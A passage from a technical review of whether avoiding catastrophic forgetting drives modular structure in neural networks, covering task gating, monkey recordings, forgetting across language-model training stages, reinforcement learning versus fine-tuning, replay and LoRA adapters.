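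So a method for preventing forgetting left the network *less* specialised. Task order cannot explain this, because the networks with and without the penalty learned the tasks in the same sequence. The team got a similar result by letting only some of a network's weights change. This suggests that when a network cannot change its connections freely, it has to use neurons that already have other connections.

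However, the network learned these two tasks mixed together in the same block of training. The comparison therefore shows how two tasks share neurons when a network learns them together while retaining older tasks. It does not show whether early tasks use different neurons from later ones, which is what matters for forgetting. A better comparison would have been between one of these tasks and the memory task the network learned before them.

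Fractional task variance can also miss implicit modules. Suppose a network has two neurons. In task A their activities always rise and fall by the same amount, and in task B one rises by as much as the other falls. The two tasks use directions at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), so they could be fully protected from each other. But each neuron varies as much in task A as in task B, so both score 0. A peak at zero can therefore occur whether two tasks overlap completely or not at all.

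### What monkeys' neurons show

The team compared its networks with recordings from the frontal cortex of two monkeys that had learned a similar pair of tasks, judging either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The fractional task variances in these recordings formed a single broad hump, as in the networks with the penalty. The team suggested that adult brains also compromise between doing the current tasks as well as possible and keeping old memories.

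The monkey recordings, however, do not clearly favour mixed neurons over specialised ones. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same recordings in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. In one monkey, about 65% of the neurons that responded significantly were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task. Flesch and colleagues later corrected their figures, which had the colour and motion labels switched, but this should not affect the total. The two analyses used different measures, so both may be right.

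How long an animal has been learning may matter too. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons over several days as animals learned a complex task. The neurons' preferences were randomly mixed at first and gradually became more structured. A mixed pattern could therefore result from incomplete learning, unrelated to protecting old memories.

### Silencing neurons by task

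Flesch and colleagues also trained simple networks on a similar pair of tasks, in which the networks had to judge either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blurred spot. A cue indicated which task applied, and training mixed the two. In the rich regime, with small starting weights, up to about 60% of the hidden neurons came to respond in only one task. Silencing these task-specific neurons reduced accuracy to about 70%, as if the network were using a single compromise rule for both tasks, while silencing the neurons that responded in both tasks did not reduce accuracy. In the lazy regime, it made little difference which kind of neuron they silenced.

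Each task-specific neuron had a positive connection from one task's cue and a negative connection from the other's. These neurons output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the spot contributes 0.5 to a neuron's input, and the cues for tasks A and B contribute 1 and −1. The neuron outputs 1.5 in task A. In task B its total input is −0.5, so it outputs zero, and training on task B does not change its weights. Korte and colleagues built the same protection into their two-module network, but here ordinary training produced it.

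This kind of gating does not fully explain why the activation function mattered so much in the 2019 experiment. Some functions that level off give negative outputs for negative inputs, so a negative input cannot silence the neuron. But the 2019 team also tried a function that levels off and outputs zero for every negative input, and networks with it still had few clusters.

These networks trained on both tasks together, so they had nothing to forget. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of training mattered in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*. They trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on the same spot tasks, either mixed at random or in two blocks, one task after the other. When the tasks were mixed, 20% of the hidden neurons became selective for one task. (This is lower than the earlier 60%, probably because the later study counted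 only neurons that also ignored the irrelevant position.) No neuron became selective when the tasks came in blocks. The network forgot the first task and applied the second task's rule to both.

This happens because the cue never changes within a block, so the network can learn the current task while ignoring it. When the second block begins, nothing in the training data rewards silencing the neurons that the first task used. This missing signal makes it hard for forgetting to produce modules, and here its effect is visible in the neurons.

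Flesch and colleagues then set the cue connections by hand, so that the first task's cue excited half of the neurons and inhibited the other half, and the second task's cue did the reverse. This stopped the networks from forgetting. To have the networks learn such connections, they added a Hebbian step after every ordinary training step, which strengthened the connections between the current cue and the neurons that were active with it. The step used Oja's rule, which makes a neuron's weights settle along the direction in which its inputs vary most. In this experiment that direction was the difference between the two cues, so the neurons developed opposite connections to them. The networks then learned the two tasks in sequence and remembered both.

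People differ from ordinary networks in that they can do *better* when they practise one task at a time. In an earlier experiment, people learned which trees would grow in each of two gardens, where the answer depended on the leaves in one garden and the branches in the other. Those who had practised one garden at a time scored higher in a later mixed test. To imitate this, Flesch and colleagues made the cue "sluggish", so that it carried over from one trial to the next:

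cue received = (1 − α) × current cue + α × cue received on the previous trial

Suppose α is 0.8. After a long block of task A, the cue on the first trial of task B is 80% A and 20% B. By the fourth trial B's share is above half, and the cue soon becomes almost entirely B and stays that way for the rest of a block of thousands of trials. But if the tasks are mixed at random, the correct task's share averages only 60%, which makes the cue a poor guide to which neurons should be active.

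With both additions, the order of training had the opposite effect. After training in blocks, 41.3% of the hidden neurons were selective for one task, whereas after mixed training, 99.4% were selective for neither.

These figures are weaker evidence that learning in sequence creates modules than they appear, because the difference between the blocked and mixed networks has two separate causes. The Hebbian step produced the selective neurons in the blocked networks, and the sluggish cue prevented them from forming in the mixed ones. Forgetting caused neither effect. The Hebbian step prevents forgetting but does not respond to it, because it links cues to active neurons without using errors on the old task.

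The method is also delicate. Networks forgot more when the blocks were longer, and the ordinary and Hebbian steps had to be carefully balanced. The method works most easily when the cue is the largest source of variation in the input. The cue was not the largest source in pictures of trees, and training on them was unstable until the Hebbian step applied only to the cue's connections. The networks also learned only two tasks, and could solve each by ignoring one feature. Flesch and colleagues note that in earlier work on longer sequences of tasks, gating had to be combined with a method that protected important weights.

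### When "incremental" means something else

The strongest statement in favour of sequential learning comes from the preprint *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*. It compares recurrent networks that learned a single cognitive task, several tasks at once, or several tasks incrementally. The incremental networks became the most modular, and they still performed better than the others after connections were selectively removed. The preprint concludes that brains may be modular partly because of "the sequential introduction of complex cognitive tasks".

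That phrase could describe two different procedures. Each new task might replace the previous one, as in the experiments on forgetting, or it might join the earlier tasks, so that the network keeps training on everything it has learned. The second procedure is closer to replay, and any extra modularity could come from conflicts between tasks trained together. The incremental networks performed well, whereas an ordinary network trained on each task once would probably have forgotten most of them. The second procedure is therefore somewhat more likely, unless the networks had some other protection against forgetting. Until the procedure is clear, the result is only suggestive evidence that forgetting produces modules.

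Networks trained on several tasks simultaneously were also more modular than networks trained on a single task, particularly when the tasks required more than the network could represent. Forgetting cannot explain that difference, because neither group learned tasks in sequence.

Wu and Gu reported a similar effect of limited capacity in 2024. Their program drew a task at random for each training batch, so the experiment does not test the effect of task order, despite the phrase "incremental multi-task learning" in the study's title. Instead, it tests the effect of growing the network during training. The network began with 84 neurons and no connections, and gained 10 connections every 500 batches until it had 800, about 11% of the possible number. Networks grown this way ended up with higher Q scores than networks that had 800 connections from the start, whether connections favoured nearby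 neurons, formed at random or followed a mixture of the two rules.

In a separate test, Wu and Gu varied the size of the network and the number of tasks it had to learn.

| Neurons | How well the network coped with many tasks | Did Q rise with the number of tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | well | no |
| 32 | well | no |
| 25 | with difficulty | yes |
| 16 | with difficulty | yes |

Wu and Gu suggest that small networks become modular because this lets them reuse their few neurons efficiently. Their data fit this explanation, but modularity appeared only in networks that had trouble learning their tasks, so it might instead be a sign of poor learning. Each curve also averages only five runs. Still, scarcity also increased specialisation in Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, though they consider it an open question whether modules can emerge from simple principles outside such controlled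 designs.

The word "continual" can also mislead. In *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023) trained 120 networks on "continual familiarity detection", in which a network receives a stream of patterns and reports whether each one matches the pattern from five steps earlier. "Continual" refers to the stream of patterns, and the task stays the same throughout. To find modules, they grouped hidden neurons whose activity rose and fell together. Over training, the groups became fewer and more distinct.

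Within a single network, modularity and accuracy increased together during training, and Gu and colleagues describe modularity as a good predictor of performance. But any two quantities that increase during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Comparing different networks at the same point in training avoids this problem. Across networks, the correlation was positive early in training but negative later, so among well-trained networks the more modular ones tended to be less accurate. Gu and colleagues suggest that strong modules may limit how much a network can represent.

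### Modules without a sequence

Johnston and Fusi trained their networks on all contexts together and still found modules. Their example of a shopper shows why. The shopper wants a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one for tomorrow. If we code ripe and now as 1, and unripe and tomorrow as −1, the shopper should take the banana when the two numbers match.

No weighted sum of the two numbers can make this choice. Suppose the rule is to take the banana whenever

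a × ripeness + b × context + c

is positive. It has to be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding those two cases cancels a and b and leaves 2c, so c must be positive. It also has to be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those gives 2c again, so c must be negative.

Two hidden neurons solve the problem if they output zero whenever their total input is negative. One receives ripeness + context − 1, and the other receives −ripeness − context − 1. The first is active only for a ripe banana wanted now, and the second only for an unripe one wanted tomorrow, so the shopper should take the banana if either is active. Each neuron works in only one context, so this is a small example of explicit modularity. The network needs this modularity to do the tasks, even when there is nothing to forget.

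A weighted sum of the input could also solve the problem if the input already contained a separate neuron for every combination, such as "ripe and now". Johnston and Fusi call this kind of input high-dimensional, and an input with one direction for each feature low-dimensional. They trained networks with one hidden layer on up to 20 yes-or-no tasks in each of two contexts, and varied the input between these two extremes.

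| Input | Few tasks in each context | Many tasks in each context |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | explicit modules | explicit modules |
| High-dimensional | no modules | implicit modules |

The number of tasks matters because a network can divide a problem in ways other than by context. For one task, using different neurons for large and small fruit might work just as well as using different neurons for each context. Dividing by size is unlikely to work for the next task too, and each further task rules out more of the alternatives to dividing by context, which always works. When the input is high-dimensional, the network doesn't need to divide the problem, but with enough tasks its activity still takes on the structure of the outputs it has to produce.

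Most inputs fall between the two extremes, and the solution a network reaches depends on whether it learns faster from the low-dimensional or the high-dimensional part of the input. Johnston and Fusi separated the two parts and trained a network on each alone. Explicit modules began to disappear at about the point where learning from the high-dimensional part became faster. Irrelevant features made the modular solution more likely. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so adding four irrelevant ones multiplies that number by 16, which slows learning from combinations but hardly affects learning from single features.

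Modules also affected later learning. Networks with low-dimensional inputs were faster at learning a third context that used the same rules as one of the first two. Networks with high-dimensional inputs could be faster when the new context had unrelated rules, but this effect was less consistent. In their 2026 revision, Johnston and Fusi reach the same conclusions and extend them from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally.

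*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) finds that a network gives two variables separate neurons if the combinations of their values in the data are "sufficiently spread". The variables do not have to be statistically independent. The paper's predictions held in both feedforward and recurrent networks. A change in the data could therefore make a network more or less modular even if its tasks and their order stayed the same.

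A network can handle conflicting tasks by having neurons work in combination, and does not always divide the tasks among them. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) describes recurrent networks that learned two tasks mixed together. The neurons had more synergy when the tasks required attention to different senses than when both tasks used the same sense. Synergy is information that several neurons carry jointly but none carries alone. It can exist within a module as well as between modules, so the result does not rule out separation.

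### Separate directions instead of separate neurons

A network that learns tasks in sequence can also keep them apart in implicit modules. Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues designed a learning rule to do this in recurrent networks (*Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning*, 2020). The rule records which directions of activity the old tasks use and preserves how activity develops along them. If a new task would interfere, the rule pushes that task's activity into directions at right angles to the old ones.

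Gradient projection, mentioned earlier as a way to protect old tasks without modules, limits which patterns of activity a change in the weights can respond to. In a recurrent network the weights also determine what the activity does next, so there is a second thing to protect. The conference NeurIPS, which published the work, noted in its review that the new rule modifies both sides of the update, unlike an earlier method. In its simplest form, such an update is

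change in weights = P_out × G × P_in

where G is the ordinary gradient step, P_in removes the directions that carried the old tasks' activity into the connections, and P_out removes the directions in which the connections drove that activity.

Suppose a network has only two directions of activity and the old task uses the first. The gradient step has four entries, which change how strongly each direction drives itself and the other. P_in removes the two entries that begin in the first direction, so the old task's activity develops as before. But the second direction can still learn to drive the first, which would let the new task's activity enter the old task's space. P_out removes that entry too, so the new task can change only how the second direction drives itself.

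Duncker and colleagues found that the rule still let similar tasks reuse similar dynamics, which made later tasks faster to learn. They also found that networks were organised differently after sequential training than after simultaneous training. This difference cannot be attributed to the order alone, because the rule is designed to change how a network learns in sequence.

The method used to protect an old task also affects whether the network's activity on that task keeps changing afterwards. *Natural continual learning* (2021) describes recurrent networks that learned several digit-recognition tasks in turn. With the paper's own protection rule or the one from Duncker and colleagues, the activity for each task changed during learning and then stayed the same. With replay, which also aims to preserve the network's answers, the activity kept changing after the network had learned the task.

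This makes the 2019 team's result harder to interpret. The team penalized changes to important weights, which produced neurons that served both of the tasks it examined. Those tasks might still have used separate directions of activity, which fractional task variance cannot detect. Measuring the angle between the two tasks' directions would show whether they did.

### What caused the separation

The table groups the main experiments by what most plausibly caused tasks to separate or kept them from doing so.

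| Cause | Experiment | Tasks in sequence? | Effect on separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task order alone | Ordinary networks in blocks (Flesch and colleagues) | yes | no task-specific neurons |
| Protection rule | Penalty on changing important weights (2019 team) | yes, but the two tasks compared arrived together | fewer task-specific neurons |
| Protection rule | Restricted directions (Duncker and colleagues) | yes | separate directions where tasks would interfere |
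| Gating | Hebbian step and sluggish cue (Flesch and colleagues) | yes | 41.3% of neurons task-specific |
| Gating | Ordinary training with a cue (Flesch and colleagues) | no | up to about 60% of neurons task-specific |
| Scarce capacity | Networks of 25 or 16 neurons (Wu and Gu) | no | Q rose with the number of tasks |
| Input geometry | Low-dimensional inputs (Johnston and Fusi) | no | explicit modules |

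Task order alone has the weakest support as a cause of modularity. Only one experiment in the table isolates it. That experiment trained a small network on two simple tasks, and the network became less specialised than it did with mixed training. The incremental preprint may be a counterexample, if training on each task stopped when the next one began.

The learning rules that separated tasks trained in sequence all gave the network something that ordinary training lacks. Duncker and colleagues' rule keeps a record of the directions that old tasks used, and the Hebbian step stores the link between a task's cue and its neurons. Researchers added both to prevent forgetting, so forgetting led to separation in these networks only through the researchers' design choices.

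A direct test would train identical networks on the same tasks, either mixed or in sequence, with or without a protection rule. It would then compare the neurons and the directions of activity that the first and last tasks use. If sequential training with protection separated those two tasks more than mixed training did, that would be good evidence that the need to avoid forgetting can shape a network within a single lifetime. The test would need to be repeated with networks of several sizes, because a large network may have room to keep its tasks apart even without that need, while a small one may have to let them overlap.

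## How much do a language model's training stages interfere with one another?

Developers train a large language model in stages, and the data can differ greatly from one stage to the next. Forgetting could push such a model towards modules only if later stages damaged what earlier ones taught and that damage affected training. Measured damage ranges from slight to severe, and only some of the methods developers use to limit it bring information about the old abilities into training.

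### The stages

In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. *Mid-training* continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of text, often rich in code or mathematics. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or another model. One form, instruction tuning, turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers sometimes repeat or alternate the last two stages.

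Each stage could overwrite a different part of what the model learned earlier. Mid-training on code could weaken general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning could replace the model's way of reasoning with its teacher's, or undo earlier safety training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could make the model stop using methods that other problems require.

### What models lose at each stage

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 openly available models with the versions they started from, using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage and wrongly after it. Average scores hide these losses, because newly correct answers make up for them. They then subtracted an estimate of the losses due to guessing:

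losses by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Here k is the number of options. The first factor estimates how many questions the model had got right by luck, and the second is how often it was wrong afterwards. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
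| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning, mainly reinforcement learning (QwQ) | Qwen2.5 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Reasoning, large broad dataset (OpenThinker3) | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning about code only (Nemotron) | Qwen2.5 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
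| Mathematics only (OpenMath2) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The B stands for billions of weights. Most of these losses are modest, and Harmon and colleagues note that they are far smaller than one would expect from the continual-learning literature. The large losses followed training on narrow data, but different teams trained these models with different methods, so we can't tell from the table whether narrowness alone was responsible.

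The smaller figures may also be partly noise, because the correction for guessing is too weak. Suppose a training stage leaves a model unchanged, and it scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after. It got about 6.7% of the questions right by luck. If it guesses again, it will miss three quarters of those, or 5% of all questions, but the formula subtracts only 1.3%. Real models often repeat their guesses, so the error is probably smaller. Further reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, yet the model lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Differences of a point or so in the table therefore mean little.

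The largest losses were often in a category called "culture", where Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% during instruction tuning. That category has only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it is weak evidence that models forget culture in general.

### Lost, or no longer elicited?

A model that gives a wrong answer after further training may still have the relevant knowledge. For example, a model trained further on code might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then carry on writing code, which makes the answer hard for a scoring program to find. Harmon and colleagues found much less apparent forgetting in such models when they included a few worked examples in the prompt than when they used the chat-style prompts they gave assistants. Some of the reasoning models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when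 the question asked for a letter. These models had lost some ability to follow instructions, but may have retained the facts.

Some large drops in performance may also overstate how much a model has forgotten. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the arithmetic game Countdown, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. It seems more likely that the model had stopped conversing normally than that it had lost everything it knew. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that models seemed to have forgotten, much like the quick relearning in Hetherington and Seidenberg's early networks.

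An ability can also become rarer without disappearing. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics with reinforcement learning and let them attempt each test problem up to 1,024 times. In most cases, training increased the number of problems a model solved on a single attempt but reduced the number it solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Across 240 problems, with 16 attempts at each, the average number of distinct approaches Qwen3-14B used per problem fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. On one coding problem, the original model used three approaches, while the trained model used binary search every time. An accuracy score would not show this narrowing. On a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, however, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34%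 to 51%.

Most earlier studies could not distinguish these cases because they mainly measured factual knowledge. According to *CapTrack* (2026), forgetting in how models behave and interact is largely unexplored.

### Larger models still forget

Experiments disagree on whether larger models forget less. In 2022 Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks did, but their largest had only about 100 million weights. Luo and colleagues later reported that among language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more.

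More recent results depend on the kind of training. In Harmon and colleagues' comparison, instruction tuning made the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model forget about 17% of what it had known, and the 32-billion-weight model about 9%. Part of this difference may arise because smaller models guess more.

Narrow fine-tuning can severely damage a model at any of the sizes tested. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on science problems, using reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. After five passes through the data, the models had lost 30 to 40 percentage points on tests of general abilities such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. They often failed to write code that compiled or to keep to a requested format, so elicitation may again explain some of the loss. Repetition was not the only cause, because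 an 8-billion-weight model kept drifting from its starting point even when all 45,000 examples were new.

These conditions were harsh because the models could already reason well, and each was then trained on one subject in another model's style. The results are better evidence about the effects of specialising a finished model than about the stages that produced it.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

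Chen and colleagues compared two ways of training models on the same tasks, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the new task and how many it lost on average on other tasks, including two safety tests.

| Model | New task | Fine-tuning: gain / loss | Reinforcement learning: gain / loss |
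|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic game | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | arithmetic game | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

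(A negative loss means a small improvement.) Reinforcement learning forgot less in every row, and in four of the six it forgot essentially nothing while learning nearly as much or more.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed an explanation. They found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the *new* task, as measured by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p_old(y) × log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

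The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives answer y before and after training. The result is averaged over prompts from the new task, and it is zero if training leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so in the simplest case it moves probability from C to A and B while keeping A three times as likely as B. The new probabilities are about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. Training on a teacher that always answers B might instead produce 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both new models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the old model to the new one is 0.43 in the first case and 2.74 in the second.

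To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify both clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone, where it only had to tell odd from even. Any even label was correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes only the 96% figure from the small network.

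In a more direct test on the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change it least and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a network that had already undergone reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. So the choice of answers, rather than the training method, protected the old task.

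Reinforcement learning tends to choose nearby answers because it is *on-policy*: the model trains on answers it has just produced, so training can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. On chemistry questions, an on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved much like ordinary reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that on-policy training matters more here than learning from mistakes, which supervised fine-tuning also lacks because it shows only correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model nearest to its starting point. The proof uses KL in the opposite direction, from new to old, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network.

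*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a teacher could cause forgetting even if all its answers are correct. In the paper's simple classifier, several words mean "yes" and several mean "no", and the answer is whichever word scores highest. Suppose the teacher always uses the same word for "yes" but varies its words for "no". Copying the teacher raises that one "yes" word's score above the rest, which turns a "no" into a "yes" on some old inputs. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct word equally, so it creates no such preference. The proof assumes that the classifier starts with no preferences among equivalent words, which isn't true of any real language model.

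Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a large shift on the new task should damage performance on old ones. If each task had its own module, a model could completely change its answers on the new task and forget nothing. The strong link between forgetting and the size of this shift, measured by KL divergence, is therefore weak evidence that these models share weights between old and new tasks.

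### Exceptions to the KL account

Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship between KL and forgetting. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. For example, reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game moved a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model by a KL of 34.9 and lowered its performance on other tasks by 0.9 points. Fine-tuning the same model on general knowledge moved it by only 3.0 but lowered its performance by 14 points. Comparing KL across different tasks may be unfair, because their answers differ in length and form, but even within a single task, a larger KL sometimes came with less forgetting.

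That last fine-tuning run used the model's own correct answers, collected before training began. The two smallest models lost between 3 and 35 points when trained this way. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory implies that the harm should be small, because such answers come from the nearest always-correct model. Collecting new answers at the start of every pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, so the examples seem to need updating as the model changes.

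Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) challenge Shenfeld and colleagues' rule more directly in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on science questions, and the version trained with reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence but forgot less. They attribute this to better preservation of the model's internal circuits. However, they measured KL divergence on the old tasks, whereas the rule concerns the new one. Their reinforcement learning also started from the fine-tuned model, so the two methods did not have the same starting point.

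Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. They argue that this happens because training changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose a model uses three strategies on an old task, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third works. If training on mathematics leaves only the first two, success falls from 20% to zero. If it leaves only the last two, in their original proportions, success rises to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. So a model can stay close to its old preferences among the surviving strategies and still lose the only one that works on an old task.

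Supervised fine-tuning did more damage in the same experiment, particularly to Gemma. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma was damaged more because its teacher was a Qwen model. Model family cannot fully explain forgetting, however, because in Chen and colleagues' experiment the Llama student forgot more than the Qwen student even though the teacher was a Llama model. Cheng and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, which may have widened the gap between the two methods. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing each method's best trade-offs.

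The difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and imitation can be small in finished models. In Harmon and colleagues' results, the 32-billion-weight model trained mainly by reinforcement learning forgot the answers to almost as many questions as the one trained by imitation. None of these studies tested a frontier model, and Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether their rule holds at that scale.

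### Protecting old abilities, or just changing less

Methods for limiting forgetting differ in whether they supply the signal about old abilities that ordinary training lacks.

*Replay and mixed data* do. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed a model that produces old behaviour a fraction β of the time and new behaviour otherwise. If the two never overlap and the model trains only on examples of the new behaviour, its loss is

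log(1 / (1 − β)) + a term that does not depend on β

When a model trains only on a new behaviour, keeping a probability β of the old one adds a loss of 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1, and zero at β = 0. Training therefore drives β to zero, even if the model can produce the old behaviour perfectly. With replay, where a fraction λ of the training examples show the old behaviour, the loss is lowest at β = λ. Real models are less vulnerable to this forgetting because a prompt usually indicates which behaviour is wanted.

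The evidence from real models is less precise. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues reduced forgetting by having a model generate its own examples to rehearse. The low losses of the broadly trained OpenThinker models are also consistent with this, though that comparison was uncontrolled. Outsiders who fine-tune a model usually do not have its pretraining data to replay.

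Replay also makes training in stages more like training on everything at once, so any modules that form could result from interference between kinds of data learned at the same time rather than from forgetting.

Lowering the learning rate makes each update smaller without changing its direction, which reduces the harm to old abilities. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for fine-tuning to a tenth, models forgot less but did not learn the new task as well, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

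*KL penalties* are harder to classify. These terms in the training objective discourage the model's answers from moving away from those of an earlier version, so they carry information about the old model. But developers usually apply them to prompts from the new task, which doesn't directly constrain how the model answers old prompts. Applying them to old prompts would be a form of replay.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found that, in theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves the old behaviour, but they assumed that its target already includes that behaviour. Adding replay does not change the target and only ensures that old examples appear often enough in small batches.

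In practice, the KL penalty has made little difference. Chen and colleagues got similar results with and without it, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions, and Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting in reinforcement learning without it. When Chavan and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, a weak penalty did not prevent forgetting, and a strong one hindered learning without preserving old abilities. Using KL to repair the model afterwards recovered only part of what had been lost. Restricting the directions in which the weights could move worked better.

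On-policy training is one of the methods that reduce change, because it keeps the model's answers close to their starting point. But the reward depends only on the new task, so two solutions can earn the same reward even if one of them destroys an old ability. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did.

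Developers can also average the weights from before and after a stage, which requires no further training. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, this helped one model slightly and made two others worse. They suggest, but did not test, the more direct remedy of penalising a model during training whenever it gets a question wrong that it used to get right. This would make forgetting part of the training objective, as Beaulieu and colleagues did for their gated network.

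## Does adding separate parts to a language model reduce forgetting?

Developers have reason to preserve a language model's old abilities, even though ordinary training on a new task does nothing to protect them. If developers try several designs, measure what each one forgets, and keep the best, designs with separate parts will spread if they forget less. Wiring that protects old skills could spread through an evolving population in much the same way. Forgetting would then lead developers to favour modular designs, even if no training step favoured modularity.

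Forgetting can explain modular structure in language models only if separate parts reduce forgetting more than the alternatives do, including simple ones such as replay, and if developers choose them for that reason. The basic methods predate today's language models. Progressive networks, from 2016, gave each new task its own new weights, and elastic weight consolidation appeared a year later.

### Low-rank adapters

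Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + B × A

where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. The number r is the adapter's rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries, and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

Whether an adapter is a module depends on how people use it. If a developer trains one adapter per task, switching it off restores the original model exactly. This is explicit modularity, but a user or a program has to choose the right adapter for each request, and what the model learns from one task doesn't help with the others. If the adapter stays on, or the developer adds B × A to W permanently, every input passes through the changed weights, so the tasks don't have separate neurons and aren't guaranteed separate directions.

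Adapters that are always active do not reliably protect old abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on 20 billion tokens of code averaged 0.617 on tests of older abilities with LoRA and 0.545 with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost the same (0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with ordinary fine-tuning).

Methods that reduce forgetting can also reduce learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when BERT, a small, older language model, learned several tasks in turn, LoRA reduced average forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6% but also lowered final accuracy across the tasks from 64.5% to 59.5%. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a 205-million-weight model trained further on mathematics learned less and forgot more with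 LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

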